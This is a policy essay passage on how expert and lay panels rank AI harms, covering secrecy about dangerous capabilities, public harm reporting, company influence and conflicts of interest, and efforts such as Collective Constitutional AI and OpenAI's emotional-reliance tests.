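Panels can still judge how bad a harm would be when the details of how to cause it are kept secret. In 2023 OpenAI published an example using a leukaemia drug to show that GPT-4, combined with other tools, could take a dangerous chemical and find substitutes that anyone could buy. A harmless example like this could show a panel what kind of danger it was weighing, but the panel would still have to rely on specialists' estimates of how likely the danger was.

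Companies can also publish results without details. The Collective Intelligence Project suggested that they release total numbers of misuse cases and the actions they took, and let outside experts vouch for the rest. This would give the public some reason to trust them while revealing little to attackers.

Simon reports that Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned against anointing particular panels or experts as the judges of an AI agent's value or harm. Ghosh wanted the public to be able to submit reports, as people do with software bugs. He argued that if society approved 20 organisations to evaluate models and excluded everyone else, it would lose insights that nobody thought to look for. Open reporting could reveal harms that neither a panel nor an expert survey has listed. But someone has to sort the reports, and a public report of a security flaw can help an attacker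 before the developer fixes it. A private channel for dangerous reports would reduce that risk, but it would also make the process less open than Ghosh wants.

### Who can bend the result

AI companies can influence an expert ranking even when few of their employees take part. Only nine of the 272 specialists in the Delphi study worked for companies that build the most advanced models, but outside specialists depend on developers for access to models and data. Phang and colleagues could analyse 3 million conversations only because OpenAI holds them. They published the instructions for their classifiers, but outsiders can't run them on the same private conversations. A company can therefore shape what specialists know about a harm by deciding which studies to support.

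Where experts work may also affect their judgment. In the 2024 Pew surveys, experts at private companies were less likely than those at universities to distrust companies' use of AI, so a panel's ranking could depend on how many of its members come from each.

Organisers have more power over what a lay panel considers than over what experts consider, because lay participants know less about what might be missing. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote two-thirds of the statements in the 2023 ranking, removed those it couldn't act on, and rewrote some that were grammatically confusing. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, which gives it some reason not to embarrass them if it needs their cooperation for its next project.

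The relationship with the company created a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it softened the criticism in the Collective Intelligence Project's report. The report criticizes most developers for having no published plans to monitor their models after release. It also says that judges in several countries had used ChatGPT to write decisions, although OpenAI's policy ruled out such uses. The decisions about wording and moderation probably affected the ranking more than the conflict of interest did.

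Disclosure helps readers correct for the influence of a specialist's employer or an organiser's statements, but it's harder to correct for a study that a company chose not to run.

### What panels have changed

The 2023 ranking is the best candidate for a panel that changed which harms a framework covers, because OpenAI had agreed in advance to respond. But the evidence that it had any influence is very weak. The other well-known exercises weren't really attempts to change a framework's coverage. The US Public Assembly didn't rank harms, and Meta's forums asked how chatbots should behave. The experts who wrote the European Code changed some of its text in response to comments, but the comments came mostly from organised stakeholders. None of these exercises is a documented case of lay people adding a harm to a framework's list or removing one.

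Panels may still have influenced which harms companies cover. Companies rarely explain who persuaded them to add a harm, and a manager who read the 2023 report might have remembered it two years later. But supporters of panels can't point to a clear success here, and they should probably say so.

Lay people have had more visible influence on how models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. For its collective alignment project in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to difficult requests, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed parts of the document.

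These exercises show that a developer can turn public opinion into concrete rules. But a rule that a chatbot should encourage people to see their friends doesn't require anyone to check whether its users still have friends. A safety framework has to specify what the developer will measure and what it will do if the result is bad.

A change to the rules can still lead to a test. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had revised the Model Spec to say that models should respect users' real-world relationships and, at the same time, that it had added emotional reliance to its standard tests. A panel that had persuaded the company to make that revision might also have influenced the tests, but clinicians had that role.

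There is no sign yet that the Delphi study's expert ranking has changed any developer's list of harms, although the study is too recent for that to mean much. The clinicians OpenAI brought in clearly did influence its tests for emotional reliance. They wrote model answers, reviewed the company's definitions and rated replies.

A panel of heavy users and their families could similarly help define emotional reliance. OpenAI's definition has to separate healthy use from an attachment that crowds out someone's relationships or obligations, and professional training only partly prepares people to draw that line. When two clinicians judged the same model reply, they agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.
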